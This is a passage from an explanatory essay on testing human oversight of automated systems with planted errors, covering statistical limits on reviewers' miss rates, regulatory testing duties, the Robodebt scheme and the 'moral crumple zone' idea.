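If reviewers catch every planted error, their true miss rate could still be as high as 9.5% with 30 errors, or 1.0% with 300, at 95% confidence. A quick approximation of this upper limit is 3 divided by the number of planted errors. If reviewers miss one of 30 errors, the limit rises to about 15%.

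Stop drills are harder to repeat, so they provide less evidence. Ten successful drills in a row are consistent with a failure rate of up to 26%, which is a reason to have a default that works when nobody answers instead of relying on the drill results.

By the same calculation, testing one reviewer takes much longer than testing the team. At ten planted errors a day, the bank's team reaches 300 in 30 working days. A single reviewer sees only about 0.6 a day and would need roughly two years. The bank can learn fairly soon how good the team is on average, but that average could hide one reviewer who approves everything. If 16 of the 17 reviewers catch every error and the last catches none, the team's miss rate is about 6%, but the bank would need only a few weeks to notice that the same reviewer made all the misses.

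Comparisons also need many planted errors. If reviewers catch 90 of 100 in the first hour of their shifts and 80 of 100 in the last, the true drop could be anywhere from almost nothing to 20 points.

All these figures apply only to the kinds of error that testers thought of planting.

### Duties to test

RTS 6 requires trading firms to check in an annual review that their systems can handle twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest volume of trades of the previous six months. Firms must also test their business continuity arrangements every year, including those for shutting down an algorithm. A stop drill would fit naturally into that test. But the rules are much more exact about how much traffic the software must handle than about how well the person watching it performs. Firms also assess their own work.

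The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 is stricter about realism. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be tested in realistic conditions against an adversary who adapts, and tested again after changes to the system. An exercise in which real operators have to stop a weapon while the enemy jams their radios would be a very good test of oversight. The directive allows such an exercise but doesn't state how often operators must succeed.

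The EU's AI Act divides this work awkwardly between providers and deployers. Under Article 9, providers must test high-risk systems before selling them, against measures and thresholds chosen in advance. Article 14 requires that people can oversee the systems effectively, but the provider doesn't know the people who will do it. The deployer knows its staff and their workload and must assign competent people, but the act doesn't expressly require it to test them. Once these articles apply, regulators could reasonably ask for results from planted-error tests as evidence of effective oversight.

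None of the three sets a minimum share of errors that people must catch. A single minimum for every system would make little sense, since missing a mistaken parking fine is much less serious than missing a mistaken target. Requiring organisations to measure and disclose the share of errors people catch seems more promising. The EDPS recommends regular external audits that cover the operators as well as the software, and presents a proposal by the legal scholar Johann Laux under which institutions would share the results of such tests.

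### Robodebt

Between 2016 and 2019, the Australian government used an automated scheme called Robodebt to recover supposed overpayments from people on benefits. Software compared the income people had reported to the benefits agency with their tax records, and discrepancies often led to a debt notice. According to the EDPS, staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices and could override them. But many sent them out without a proper review because internal targets rewarded volume over accuracy.

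The central error was in the method, which often spread a person's annual income evenly over 26 fortnights, although benefits depended on what people earned in each fortnight. Suppose somebody earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost their job and claimed benefits for the second half. The average is A$1,000 a fortnight, so the software would treat them as having earned that amount while reporting no income. A reviewer who checked the arithmetic would find it correct. In 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt calculated this way was unlawful.

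The reviewers' role made each notice look like a decision that an official had checked. A test with planted arithmetic errors might have made the scheme look better, since a diligent clerk would have caught them. The test would have exposed the real fault only if the testers had included a person with irregular work and asked whether the debt was real. Testers should therefore start with some cases where they know the truth about the person, not only the correct output of the procedure. Complaints and successful appeals are a good source of such cases.

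### The moral crumple zone

The EDPS uses Robodebt to illustrate the assumption that operators have "fitting intentions". It is a slightly poor example because management set the targets, as the EDPS acknowledges. A clerk who spent an hour on each notice would have missed the target without changing much.

The researcher Madeleine Elish calls the role such people can end up playing a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, as the EDPS summarises the idea, the human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation. The clerk with 24 seconds per payment is in this position, because after a large fraud the log would show the clerk's name beside the approval.

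When oversight fails, it is often unclear who is to blame. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was watching a television show on a phone. The driver could have watched the road, and later pleaded guilty to endangerment. American accident investigators found that Uber had also not done enough to make sure its drivers were watching the road, but prosecutors didn't charge the company. Attention fades quickly when there is nothing to do, so Uber could have predicted that some of its drivers would stop watching, even if it couldn't know which.

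Planted-error tests can help divide blame fairly. If a bank knows that its reviewers catch 14% of serious errors under their normal workload, it can't plausibly claim that a reviewer who missed one yesterday was unusually careless. If everyone else catches 95% and one person catches 20% under the same conditions, that person may need training or a different job. The same tests can create a new crumple zone if managers use the scores to discipline reviewers and leave the workload alone. One safeguard is to send the results first to whoever sets staffing and targets, and to make that person explain in writing what they changed.
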